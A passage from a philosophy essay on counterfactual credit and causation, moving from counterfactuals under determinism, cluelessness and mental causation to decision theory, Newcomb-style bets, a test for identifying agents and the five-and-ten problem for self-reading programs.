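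This would be a poor way to give Rosa credit. Suppose she almost never ignores a burst pipe that she hears, but early in the evening there was a 5% chance that she would fall ill and a reliable relief guard would take her shift. If it was never more uncertain than that whether she would close the valve, the branchpoint is early in the evening. If Rosa didn't close the valve, she was probably ill, the relief guard closed it and the stock stayed dry. Her credit would fall to almost nothing *because* she is so conscientious. Fernandes does not intend her method for such cases. She argues that reasoning from evidence and working out what someone controls require separate relations, and that Lewis went wrong by expecting one relation to serve both purposes.

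An intervention belongs to the second kind. We suppose that the valve is changed, but not by an illness or anything else that would affect the stock in other ways. Lewis's miracle and Dorr's slightly different nerve cells are both ways this could happen, so Rosa is credited with £39,000 on either account.

### Keeping both the laws and the past

Gallow rejects the choice between them. If you had chosen differently, he maintains, no law would have failed *and* the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. He wants both claims partly because denying either gives odd advice about bets on the laws or the past. They seem to contradict determinism only if we accept a principle for combining counterfactuals:

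If Q would have been true, and R would have been true, and Q and R together entail S, then S would have been true.

Suppose that if you had chosen differently, the laws of nature would have been the same, and so would the initial conditions. Together, these laws and initial conditions entail your actual choice. Suppose also the principle that if several things would have been true, then whatever they jointly entail would have been true too. It follows that you would have made the same choice even if you had chosen differently, which is absurd. Most philosophers conclude that either the laws or the initial conditions would have been different, but Gallow rejects the principle instead.

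He bases this on an account of causal models in which a counterfactual is true if some *correct* model supports it, and the variables in a correct model must be free to take any combination of values. One correct model contains your choice and whether a miracle occurs. Your choice has no influence on miracles, so when we intervene on the choice, there are still no miracles. Another correct model contains your choice and the initial conditions, which also stay as they were. But no correct model contains all three, because two of them settle the third. In the row of cells, we could likewise vary the value of cell 5 along with either the initial row or the law, but we couldn't set all three independently.

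So Gallow's theory doesn't settle whether "if you had chosen differently, either a law would have failed or the initial conditions would have been different" is true, though it sounds like a claim that everyone in the dispute should accept. Gallow agrees that it seems undeniable in ordinary English, but doubts that it is about what your choice would have caused.

His account matches the practice of intervening on a model more closely than rival accounts do, but it does not guarantee a single complete history in which you chose differently. This may not matter much for assigning credit, since we need only the items to which V gives a value, and a single model can usually include all of them.

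### Laws that permit only one history

Ordinary determinism allows many possible histories, one for each way the universe could have started. Chen (2024), in *Strong Determinism*, considers laws that allow exactly one. We could make the row of cells strongly deterministic by adding a second law requiring every cell to start at 0. We could then no longer use the changed-past reading, because a different past would also break a law.

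We could always add a law for our universe that lists the initial position and momentum of every particle. That would take 6N numbers for N particles, and nobody would accept such a complicated statement as a law. Chen's realistic example, the *Everettian Wentaculus*, is much simpler. It combines the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which all the possible results of a measurement occur in different branches of reality, with a simple law that specifies one initial quantum state. He argues that we might never be able to find out by observation whether our world is like this.

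Under strong determinism, no lawful history contains a different act. On the standard semantics, a claim about what would have happened in a lawful alternative is then vacuously true, because no such alternative exists. Chen concludes that, on theories that define causation by counterfactual dependence, every event causes every other. Rosa would then get credit for the fall of Rome, which would itself get credit for the dry stock.

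That seems a good reason to allow counterfactuals in which a physical law is broken, at least in such a world. Lewis's reading still works there, and so does an intervention, since we can delete an equation whether or not the laws permit the result. The many-worlds version may offer another solution, because the one permitted history can contain branches where people in Rosa's position act differently.

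### Credit for hurricanes and births

Rosa's £39,000 covered one night at one warehouse. If small differences grow, her act also affected much else. *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich, 2025) quotes at length the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. Helping her delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and the slightest change in timing affects which child they conceive. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, then depends on the help. A small movement can also affect later hurricanes.

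If this is right, everyone's full counterfactual credit is enormous, and nobody knows whether it is positive or negative. Greaves calls this *cluelessness*. An old reply is that the effects of an act die away like ripples on a pond, but it is hard to see how they could if the act changes who exists. Another is that the good and bad effects cancel out in the long run. Greaves objects that the differences between possible futures can be large and we have no reason to expect them to balance.

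She has a better reply for many cases, which is to use expected consequences instead of actual ones. Suppose that helping the lady might lead to future E₁ and not helping to E₂, but the reverse is just as likely. If each possibility has probability p, together they add

p[V(E₁) − V(E₂)] + p[V(E₂) − V(E₁)] = 0

to the expected difference between helping and not helping. Rosa's expected credit can therefore still be about £11,000, as it was when she didn't know whether the drain was blocked. Her credit in hindsight remains unknown, because inspecting the drain tells us nothing about the hurricanes.

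The probabilities are unlikely to match exactly. Someone who helps the lady is more likely to befriend her, for instance, or to fall in love with her son. Friederich therefore requires only that we have no reason to think the unforeseeable consequences of one act would be systematically better than those of the other.

He also questions how much these remote effects should count as anyone's doing. Suppose the delay led to the conception of a boy called Max. Max would plausibly not have existed without the help, but this dependence is *sensitive*, because a small change in any of a vast number of other details would have broken it. A light switch, by contrast, turns on a lamp in all sorts of circumstances. Friederich thinks it is arbitrary to pick out the help as *the* cause of Max. Gallow makes a related point about the Defenestration of Prague in 1618. It would not have happened if Jesus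 had never been born, but his birth did not make it happen, since slight variations in the birth could have led to a very different history.

These distinctions explain why it sounds silly to thank someone for Max, but they don't change the result of the subtraction. Everyone whose timing mattered gets full counterfactual credit for him, just as each of Parfit's four rescuers got credit for a hundred lives. If a million acts were each necessary, and the other possible children were all as valuable as each other, each act's Shapley value would be a millionth of the difference between Max and one of those children. That figure is more sensible for sharing out thanks, though nobody could list the million acts.

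The choice between a small miracle and a changed past may also matter for remote outcomes. Suppose somebody spins a roulette wheel in Tokyo as Rosa reaches the valve. On Lewis's reading, the ball lands where it actually did, because the miracle happens in Rosa's head and has no noticeable effect on the wheel before the ball settles. On Dorr's reading, the universe would have been slightly different all along, and holding fixed only the laws and the approximate past does not guarantee that the ball would have landed on the same number. Rosa could then get credit for a stranger's winnings. Dorr can avoid this by also holding the Tokyo result fixed, since he allows the context to determine what else we hold fixed.

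Taking expectations helps less when we have real reasons on both sides, which Greaves calls *complex cluelessness*. Her example is a donation that saves children from malaria. It may also change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Those effects could outweigh the lives saved, and nobody knows how to weigh the arguments, so we can't assume that the possibilities cancel. Greaves suggests choosing projects mainly for their expected long-term effects. Friederich thinks the worry is less serious for attempts to do good in the near term, and that Greaves's advice may make it worse, because deliberate attempts to shape the distant future are especially hard to predict and prone to backfire.

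## Deciding which physical system gets the credit

Even if we know what would have happened had Rosa left the valve open, we still need a reason to credit her with the £39,000 rather than her neurons, her training or the state of the universe in 1900, because all of these belong to one physical process. Bertrand Russell argued that fundamental physics contains no causes at all, which would mean that Rosa was not a cause of the outcome. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that if her neurons were enough to move her hand, her intention contributed nothing further. According to the regress argument, the causes of her act deserve as much credit for its results as she does, and so do the causes of those causes, back to the early universe.

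### Equations without causes

In "On the Notion of Cause", which Kutach dates to 1913, Russell argued that there is no law of cause and effect and that we can do without the idea. His reason was that our best physical theories consist of equations relating quantities at different times and places, and none of those quantities is labeled as a cause.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright replied in 1979 that we can't do without the idea of causation if we want to know which strategies work. Her example was an insurance company for college teachers whose customers lived longer than other people. Buying a policy plainly doesn't lengthen anyone's life, but we couldn't learn that from a law that perfectly described this pattern unless we also knew what causes what.

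James Woodward's *interventionist* account explains what this extra knowledge is. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An example in the online essay *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* shows how this can distinguish systems that obey the same equation. The voltage across a resistor equals the current multiplied by the resistance. If the power supply fixes the voltage, swapping in a resistor with twice the resistance halves the current and leaves the voltage unchanged. If the supply fixes the current, the same swap doubles the voltage and leaves the current unchanged. Engineers therefore say that the voltage causes the current in the first circuit and the current causes the voltage in the second.

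A reader of the essay objected that unless someone really swaps the resistor, this only explains one counterfactual by another. The author agreed that counterfactuals ultimately belong to our models, but pointed out that a model is useful only if it matches the world. Woodward likewise concedes that he can't define causation in non-causal terms, since an intervention is itself a kind of cause. That circularity seems acceptable here, because we want to know whether Rosa's act made a difference, and for that we need a reliable test more than a definition.

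Physics may also help explain why we pick out some things as causes and ignore others. When one neuron makes another fire, the exact laws guarantee the result only given the complete physical state of the surroundings, including the person's liver. Kutach names the neuron as the cause because a much larger fraction of the possible small changes to it, compared with those to the liver, would stop the other neuron from firing. Similarly, a small change in Rosa's brain just before she reached the valve would have been far more likely to leave the valve open than a small change in the shelves. This sensitivity comes in degrees, so there will be borderline cases.

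### Rosa's intention and her neurons

Kim argued against *non-reductive physicalism*, the view that mental properties depend entirely on physical ones without being identical to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls his argument the leading objection to this view. One property *supervenes* on another if the first can't differ unless the second does. By Kim's *exclusion principle*, if a property is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect. Rosa's intention to close the valve supervenes on the state of her neurons, and that state was causally sufficient to move her hand, so by this principle her intention didn't cause the movement.

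In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies test the exclusion principle on research by Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech. Andersen's group recorded neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. A program using average firing rates predicted with 67.5% accuracy which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Many sequences of firings give the same average, so many neural states can realise one intention.

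Stephen Yablo argued that a cause should be no more specific than its effect requires. In his example, someone trains a pigeon to peck at anything red and then shows it a crimson target. The crimson color was enough to make the pigeon peck, but the pigeon would have pecked at scarlet too, so it seems better to name the redness as the cause.

List and Menzies turn this into a test. F makes a difference to G if

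1. G would be present if F were present, and
2. G would be absent if F were absent.

They apply the first condition to all the closest possible situations, including ones slightly different from what happened, so it can fail even when F and G are both present. Suppose a drug cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150 mg. "More than 50 mg" fails the first condition, because 100 mg would not have cured him. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because 200 mg would also have cured him, while "at least 150 mg" meets both.

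To apply the test to Rosa, let N1 be the neural state that realised her intention, N2 another state that would have realised the same intention, and N3 a state in which she intends to walk on.

| Neural state | Intends to close the valve | Closes it, ordinary case | Closes it, if only N1 can produce the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 (actual) | yes | yes | yes |
| N2 | yes | yes | no |
| N3 | no | no | no |

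Ordinarily, if N1 had been absent, her brain would probably have been in a very similar state, such as N2, and she would still have closed the valve. N1 therefore fails the second condition. Her intention meets both conditions, so it is the difference-maker. List and Menzies call this *downwards exclusion*, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one.

The last column can give the opposite result. If N2 could just as easily have occurred, Rosa might have had the same intention and left the valve open, so the intention fails the first condition. N1 meets both conditions and is the only difference-maker. Similarly, if the pigeon had learned to peck only at crimson, the cause would be the target's being crimson, not its being red.

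If N2 was a more remote possibility than N1, both the intention and N1 pass the test. List and Menzies prove that this happens only when the intention makes a difference and the effect would disappear in all the closest situations where another state realised the intention. Whether the exclusion principle holds therefore depends on the particular system, and analysing the concept of causation alone cannot settle it. List and Menzies expect most mental causes to resemble the ordinary case, because people usually want a causal claim to hold even if the details change slightly.

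### Do the neurons really do nothing?

Kim would not accept the test, because he understood causation as *production*, a stronger relation than counterfactual dependence. List and Menzies reply that he never explained this relation. If production only means being reliably sufficient for an effect, then a man causes himself not to get pregnant by taking a contraceptive pill. The reply is somewhat persuasive, but someone else might be able to explain production better.

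I think there is a more serious problem with downwards exclusion. The argument against N1 is that N2 would have moved Rosa's hand anyway. By the same argument, Suzy didn't break the bottle, because Billy's rock would have broken it anyway. List and Menzies set preemption aside and explain why an intention and its neural state are not an ordinary pair of independent causes. But N2 is a backup for N1, much as Billy's throw is a backup for Suzy's. If we give each state its own variable and hold N2 at "absent", as the modified Halpern–Pearl definition allows, removing N1 leaves the valve open. N1 is then a cause after all. (One could object to using separate variables for two states that exclude each other.)

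The disagreement looks less deep when the causal claims are stated as contrasts. The valve closed because N1 occurred rather than N3, but it made no difference that N1 occurred rather than N2. Someone can accept both claims and say that the neurons and the intention caused the same movement. *Experiments on Causal Exclusion* describes philosophers who take this view and see no problem with the resulting overdetermination.

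Yablo offered another way to avoid the competition. In Harbecke's reconstruction, properties related as red is to crimson don't compete as causes, and mental properties are related to physical ones in the same way. List and Menzies don't rely on this. Anything crimson must be red as a matter of logic, but many physicalists think the link between neural states and minds could have been different.

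We can credit Rosa with the £39,000 if the neurons don't *exclude* her intention as a cause. The neurons are also part of her, so crediting them with the dry stock would hardly give the credit to somebody else.

### Back to the early universe

*Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism* quotes several versions of the regress worry. In one, from the philosopher Richard Taylor, the inner states that move my body arise from circumstances that existed before I was born, and none of these could have been different given what came before them.

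It's true that Rosa's hearing the water was also a but-for cause, so it too has a counterfactual credit of £39,000. But that doesn't reduce her own credit, because counterfactual credits aren't shares of a total.

The causes of an act also don't automatically inherit its credit. If the pipe had not burst, the stock would have been dry and the boiler would have kept running, so the night would have been worth £100,000. The burst pipe's credit is £99,000 − £100,000 = −£1,000, although it led to an act with a credit of £39,000. Kutach discusses a similar case, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. He survived because he ducked, and he ducked because of the boulder, but it sounds wrong to say that the boulder saved him. (Kutach thinks there is also a reason to say that it did, since the exact physical state that included the boulder determined his survival.)

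The state of the universe in 1900 does badly on List and Menzies's test. An exact description of it is too specific, because on Dorr's view of counterfactuals, the closest lawful worlds with a slightly different 1900 stay almost identical to ours, and Rosa still closes the valve in them. A rough description is too vague, because the large-scale facts about 1900 don't guarantee that Rosa will be born. A description somewhere between these might pass, but it would probably have to be artificial, such as "a state that leads to Rosa closing the valve".

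That still leaves many nearby causes, and our reason for asking can help us choose among them. In a reader's comment on *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?*, a coroner finds that arsenic caused Mr Smith's death, while a judge finds that Mrs Smith did. Both are right, but only Mrs Smith can be tried for it. The same reader suggests that we usually name a factor that varies and that we can control, which is why we blame fires on dropped matches and seldom on oxygen.

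### Two chess programs in one computer

In *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett (2010) argue that people who think free will and determinism conflict are confused about possibility and causation. One confusion is that nobody in a deterministic universe could have done otherwise. Another is that nobody could take credit for causing an event, because conditions at the universe's birth had already settled it.

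Taylor and Dennett compare a deterministic universe to a computer playing chess, according to Information Philosopher's critical reply, *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* The computer has only pseudo-random numbers, which look random but come out in the same order every time the machine restarts. Taylor and Dennett think real chance would add no worthwhile opportunities or abilities.

Suppose two chess programs, A and B, play a thousand games on a computer, with pseudo-random numbers making the games differ. If we restart the machine and run the series again, every move will be the same. In one game, A doesn't castle, and it loses. If we ask whether A could have castled in exactly the same state, the answer is no, as it would be for every move that any program failed to make.

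A programmer who wants to improve A can learn more by returning to that position and slightly varying the pseudo-random numbers or the thinking time. If A castles in 40 of 100 runs, it was able to castle, and some small detail stopped it. If A never castles because nobody gave it the rule, she knows what to add. This is the same kind of experiment as the reruns used to train search models.

We can credit wins in the same way. If A wins 700 of the thousand varied games, it is probably the better player. If it won one game but usually loses when we vary the numbers, it was probably lucky. Both programs are deterministic, so determinism can't explain why A wins more often, but a better method of searching for moves can.

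Someone who thinks determinism rules out free action will complain that this changes their question, which was whether A could have castled with *everything* as it was. I think the complaint is fair, but answering that question doesn't help anyone decide which program played well. It may matter more for deciding whether a person deserves blame.

### A choice as a calculation

The programs also show how an act can be determined and still be a choice. In *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher describes choosing as a mechanical process that considers possible acts, works out what would follow from each and selects one accordingly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and AI, similarly holds that the acts someone "could" do are those that this process treats as available before it finishes. On these accounts, Rosa settled her act even though physics also settled it, because physics did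 so through the process in her brain that compared closing the valve with leaving it open.

When we suppose a different choice, we still have to decide which part of that process to change. *Decision theory*, an online post about how agents might calculate what they could do, describes three options. We could change the act itself, the physical circuitry that produces it, or the output of the abstract calculation that the circuitry carries out. Yudkowsky proposes the last of these.

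The options can give different amounts of credit. Suppose identical copies of a chess program run on two computers, face the same position and each win £10 with the same move. If we change the act on one computer, only that computer's win disappears, so the credit is £10. If we change the output of the calculation, both copies play differently and both wins disappear, so the credit is £20. The £10 figure suits an owner deciding whether to unplug one machine, and the £20 figure suits a programmer deciding whether to keep the code.

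In the discussion below the post, one reader objects to treating the calculation as an abstract object outside any particular machine. He argues that it would be less mysterious to say directly that the two physical processes are similar. This would avoid a strange kind of cause, but we would then have to decide how similar two processes must be before changing one means changing the other.

### A test for agents

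If a stone happened to block the burst pipe and keep the stock dry, it would earn counterfactual credit, but nobody would call it an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Rosa would leave the valve open if she learned that closing it flooded the floor, whereas the stone would not move if the pipe were wider.

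The definition also distinguishes Rosa closing the valve on purpose from her closing it by accident. If she stumbled against the lever in the dark, she would have stumbled the same way even if the lever had released more water. In that case, her closing the valve was no more a decision than the stone's blocking the pipe.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse standing between two squares on an icy floor. The mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

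0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left the chance is 0.3. Swapping the probabilities for the cheese also swaps these two figures, so a mouse that has learned about the swap will go left. A mouse that always went right from habit would not adapt, and so would not count as an agent in this situation.

The system has to be able to find out about the change. If someone secretly reversed the cheese's position for one trial, even a clever mouse would go the wrong way. The experimenter therefore makes the change on every trial and waits for the mouse to finish learning before recording what it does.

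Similar experiments can show what the mouse wants. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse will stop adjusting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give a procedure that uses such experiments to identify every decision and every goal in a system, and prove that it works under five assumptions. One is that agents always respond in the best possible way, which is a strong assumption to make about a person such as a night guard.

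A thermostat is a harder case than a stone. If we rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* does count as one. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most programs that learn by trial and error and then stop learning.

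This partly answers the regress. The early universe would not have been arranged differently if valves had worked the other way round, so it is not an agent. But Rosa's employer would have trained its guards differently, so it passes the test too. We can trace the credit back from one agent to another without reaching the Big Bang, but the definition doesn't specify which agent to stop at.

The procedure can also miscount agents. Kenton and colleagues show that it merges a person and a robot into one agent when the two share exactly the same goal. In another example, it fails to recognise an agent whose way of deciding can affect its own goal only by changing how a second agent decides.

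The result also depends on the choice of variables. If a model leaves out a decision but includes its immediate effects, the procedure labels those effects as decisions. One common kind of learning program contains an "actor" that selects actions and a "critic" that estimates how good they are. A detailed model of this program shows two agents with different goals, while a coarser one shows a single agent, and Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate. We could also describe the warehouse as a firm with one goal or as a firm and a guard with different goals. The test can show that Rosa and her employer are both agents, but we would need another rule, such as the Shapley value or her contract, to divide the £39,000 between them.

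## Using counterfactual credit to make a choice

An agent who has to decide what to do can work out the credit she could expect from each act and choose the act with the most. Rosa expected a credit of £11,000 for closing the valve, so she should close it. *Causal decision theory* makes this the general rule. Because the baseline is the same for every act, she can leave it out and compare

U(A) = Σ Pr(O would result if she did A) × V(O),

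where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O. *Evidential decision theory* uses the probability of each outcome given that she does A:

EV(A) = Σ Pr(O given A) × V(O).

This measures how good the news that she had done A would be. Weirich (2015), in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes the dispute as one between aiming for good effects and aiming for good news.

The two usually agree, because acts with good effects are good news. The standard exception is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that one. The evidential values are

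one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000  
both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes. The money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, so taking both gets you $1,000 more either way. A friend who could see inside the opaque box would always tell you to take both.

### A bet on the past

Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends evidential decision theory, thinks determinism provides a better argument against causal decision theory than Newcomb's problem does. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, a gambler who is certain of determinism must choose between two bets on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the world was one that would cause her to take Bet 2.

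| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

She can't affect yesterday, and Bet 1 is better in both columns. If p is her probability for P, and P would be just as true or false whichever bet she took, then

U(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1  
U(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10.

In causal decision theory, Bet 1 is therefore worth $9 more than Bet 2, whatever p is. But under determinism, P is true if she takes Bet 2 and false if she takes Bet 1. So everyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1, and everyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1.

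Counterfactual credit gives strange results here. A gambler who takes Bet 1 and loses $1 has a credit of $9, because P is false and she would have lost $10 on Bet 2. A gambler who takes Bet 2 and wins $1 has a credit of −$9, because P is true and she would have won $10 on Bet 1. Someone who always chose the bet with the higher credit would lose $1 every time.

The wording of P matters. Wolfgang Schwarz objects in the blog post *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that it is not clear that a proposition like P is outside her control, since it implies that she will take Bet 2. Ahmed's exact version does not use the word "cause". It is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws of our actual world, determines that she will lower her hand, which is the signal for Bet 2. Whether P would have been true in another situation therefore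 depends only on what the world was like on that day. On the small-miracle reading, a different choice today would leave that day unchanged, so P would have the same truth value.

Ahmed also describes the choice in another way, on which Bet 1 could win only if a law of nature failed. Taking it then amounts to betting, at odds of 10 to 1, against laws that the gambler is certain will hold.

Ahmed gives a version of the case in which the laws involve chance, to answer the objection that the case simply shows that nobody chooses freely in a deterministic world. If the laws make it 80% likely that her act matches a past state in the relevant way, and the stakes are $3 and $1 instead of $10 and $1, Bet 1 still dominates, but she should expect to lose 20 cents on it (0.2 × $3 − 0.8 × $1) and to gain 20 cents on Bet 2.

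Ahmed reports that everyone he asked, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2, but Schwarz doesn't share the intuition. Adam Elga, quoted in McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, observes that the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem applies just as well to Bet 1, so people who accept it there are under pressure to accept it here.

### A bet on the laws

Ahmed's companion case, from *Causal Decision Theory* (2013), is harder to accept. In McNamara's version, the gambler is almost certain that L, a deterministic system of laws, is true. She can bet on L or against it, and wins $1 if right and nothing if wrong. Betting on L seems obviously better.

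Suppose L is true and we use the small-miracle reading. If she bets on L, she wins. If she had bet against it, a small miracle would have made L false, so she would have won that bet too. If she bets against L, she loses, and she would also have lost by betting on it. Her choice therefore makes no difference when L is true, so only the small chance that L is false can give her a reason to prefer one bet. Causal decision theory never prefers the bet on L, and it requires the bet against L if she thinks there is any chance that L would be false whatever she did.

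Elga poses the difficulty as two questions in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*. If you care only about speaking the truth and are confident that a deterministic theory is true, must you say so when asked? And must you take both boxes in Newcomb's problem? Causal decision theorists want to answer yes to both, but many existing decision theories are inconsistent with those answers.

The changed-past reading handles both of Ahmed's cases. L would have been true whichever bet the gambler made, and P would have changed with her choice. But Gallow shows that this reading has problems with other bets. Suppose the gambler is certain that the universe began in state c.

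| | It began in state c | It began in another state |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

She should obviously take A. But if she takes A and gets $10, then on this reading the universe would have begun differently if she had taken B, and she would have got $11. If she takes B and gets $1, she would have got nothing from A. This reading therefore favours B by $1 either way. If we replace "it began in state c" with "no law is ever broken", the small-miracle reading favours B for the same reason.

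Another of Schwarz's posts, *Decision-making under determinism*, traces these problems to a single difficulty. The agent controls neither the past nor the laws, but we can't vary her choice while holding both fixed.

### Is it a decision at all?

The causal decision theorist James Joyce replied in 2016 that an agent in such a case has nothing to decide, because if she could not have done otherwise, she could not have done better. This seems to imply that nobody in a deterministic world ever makes a decision. According to Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Joyce avoids that result by making whether an agent has a decision depend on how we describe the possibilities. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella considers rain and no rain, and neither settles what she will do. The gambler has to consider P and its negation, and each of these does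 settle her act, so in considering them she is finding out what she will do rather than deciding.

Sandgren and Williamson find it odd that caring about P should turn a choice into a non-choice. They also describe a case where the reply doesn't help. An agent has three acts, and each of three possible past states rules out exactly one of them. The first act would pay $100 in the state that rules it out, and it pays nothing in the other two. Each of the other acts pays $10 whenever it is possible. Two acts remain possible in every state, so she has a decision even by Joyce's standard. But if she thinks the state that rules out the first act is likely enough, causal decision theory recommends that act, even though it can never pay anything.

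Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* adds a case in which an agent is very confident, but not certain, that determinism is true. Betting on determinism wins her $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses her $1,000,000 if it is true and wins her $1 if it is false. If she really decides only when determinism is false, she should evaluate her options on that assumption and so bet against determinism, risking $1,000,000 to win $1. This seems a decisive objection to extending Joyce's reply this far.

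Sandgren and Williamson would keep causal decision theory but ignore any outcome that the agent is certain would require a breach of the laws. That leaves only the loss of $1 for Bet 1 and only the win for Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2. In the usual Newcomb's problem she isn't certain that any outcome would require a breach, so she still takes both boxes. Sandgren and Williamson leave open what she should do if she is only 99% sure that an outcome is impossible.

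Kment replies with a case in which a coin was tossed yesterday, with a 60% chance of landing tails. P is now the proposition that the past and the laws determine that you won't raise your arm. Raising your arm wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins $1 only if P is true and the coin landed tails. If you raise your arm, P is false, so you win only on heads and have a 40% chance of winning. If you keep it down, P is true, and you have a 60% chance. But winning and losing are both lawful whatever you do, so there is no outcome to ignore, and the selective theory gives the same answer as the ordinary one, which is to raise your arm.

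### Mixing the two theories

Kment's own theory combines the causal and evidential rules. Call everything that the agent's decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws, the *unaffected facts*. She should evaluate each act on the assumption that these facts permit it. Let d be the probability, on that assumption, that they also settle whether she does it. The value of the act is

d × (its evidential value if they settle it) + (1 − d) × (its causal value if they don't).

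The gambler is certain of determinism, so d = 1 and she takes Bet 2. In Newcomb's problem, someone who is certain that the unaffected facts leave both options open has d = 0 and takes both boxes.

But someone who is certain of determinism should take one box, even though the predictor has no influence on her choice and she has none on the prediction. Even a small credence in determinism can be enough. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the million is there, and that the predictor is 99% accurate whether or not determinism is true. If the unaffected facts settle her act, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. If they don't, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. Taking one box therefore has the higher expected value whenever d, her credence in determinism, is above 1/980, so many people who now take both boxes would have to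 change their minds.

The recommendation also changes abruptly. She should take both boxes if she is certain that the past gave her actual choice a 99.99% chance, but only one if she is certain that the past guaranteed it. Kment accepts this and replies that the change follows from evaluating each act on the assumption that the unaffected facts permit it. He argues that she can infer nothing about the prediction from that assumption when both acts are possible, but a great deal when only one is.

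Kment's theory can also imply that someone should deny a law, L, that she believes. Suppose there is a 60% chance that L is true and the past determines that she will deny it, a 10% chance that L is true and the past determines that she will affirm it, and a 30% chance that L is false and she could do either. Given that she can affirm L, the probability that L is true is 10/(10 + 30) = 1/4. Given that she can deny it, the probability that L is false is 30/(60 + 30) = 1/3. So she should deny L, although she is 70% confident that it is true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but many who objected to causal decision theory because of the bet on the laws presumably won't.

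### Changing the counterfactuals instead

Gallow does not change the rule and relies on his own theory of counterfactuals, which holds both the past and the laws fixed. Bet A then pays $10 and Bet B pays $1, whether the bets concern miracles or the initial state. Ahmed's original bet looks harder for this approach, because if the past would have been the same, P would have been too, and Bet 1 still seems better by $9. Williamson and Sandgren's *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* makes a similar proposal, allowing impossible worlds where the past and the laws are the same but the act is different. Kment raises the same objection to it.

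McNamara thinks that what we hold fixed depends on which question is salient. In Dorr's example of the philosopher Frank, the salient question is whether L is a law, so we should hold the answer fixed when we ask what would have happened if someone had given Frank a glass of water. A gambler betting on L makes the same question salient. If she holds the answer fixed, betting on L is better whenever she thinks L is probably true. McNamara argues that his approach gives the intuitive answers to both of Ahmed's cases and still recommends taking both boxes. With any theory of this kind, we risk choosing the bet first and using that choice to decide which question is salient.

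### A program that can read its own code

The gambler doesn't know what she is determined to do. A computer program might be able to prove it. In the *five-and-ten problem*, a program has to take either a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and chooses by looking for proofs of how much it would get from each note. Let S be the statement

(I take the five → I get $5) and (I take the ten → I get $0).

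The arrow is the "if" of ordinary logic, which makes a conditional true whenever its first part is false. Suppose that the program searches for long enough and that, if S has a proof, it comes across that proof before any other comparison of the notes. We can then argue as follows:

1. If S has a proof, the program finds it, compares $5 with $0 and takes the five.
2. If the program takes the five, it gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is true as well.
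3. So if S has a proof, S is true. The program can prove this by examining its own code.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if S has a proof, S is true" can also prove S.
5. So S has a proof, and the program takes the five.

The statement the program proved, "If I take the ten, I get $0", is true because the program never takes the ten, and it never takes the ten because it proved the statement. The mistake is to use a logical conditional where the choice requires a counterfactual conditional.

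One repair is to use an intervention, which sets the act to "takes the ten" and gives a payoff of $10. This works well here, but a programmer has to mark in advance which part of the world is the act. It is also less clear what to do if a copy of the program is running elsewhere.

Another fix is to make the program occasionally choose at random. It then sometimes takes the ten, so it can no longer prove that it never does, and it can estimate what the ten is worth. But random choices can turn out badly, and a random act may have different consequences from a deliberate one, especially if other agents can tell which it was.

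A third repair is to add a contrary rule that makes the program immediately take a note if it ever proves that it won't take that note. Suppose S had a proof. The program can also prove from the rules of the game that taking the ten gets it $10. Since it can't get both $10 and $0, it could prove that it won't take the ten, and the new rule would make it take the ten. It would then have proved something false, which a sound proof system can't do. So S has no proof, and the program can find the correct comparison. But a real program can search only for a limited time, so the rule protects it only if it searches further for proofs about its own act than for proofs about the money.

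### Two copies, one decision

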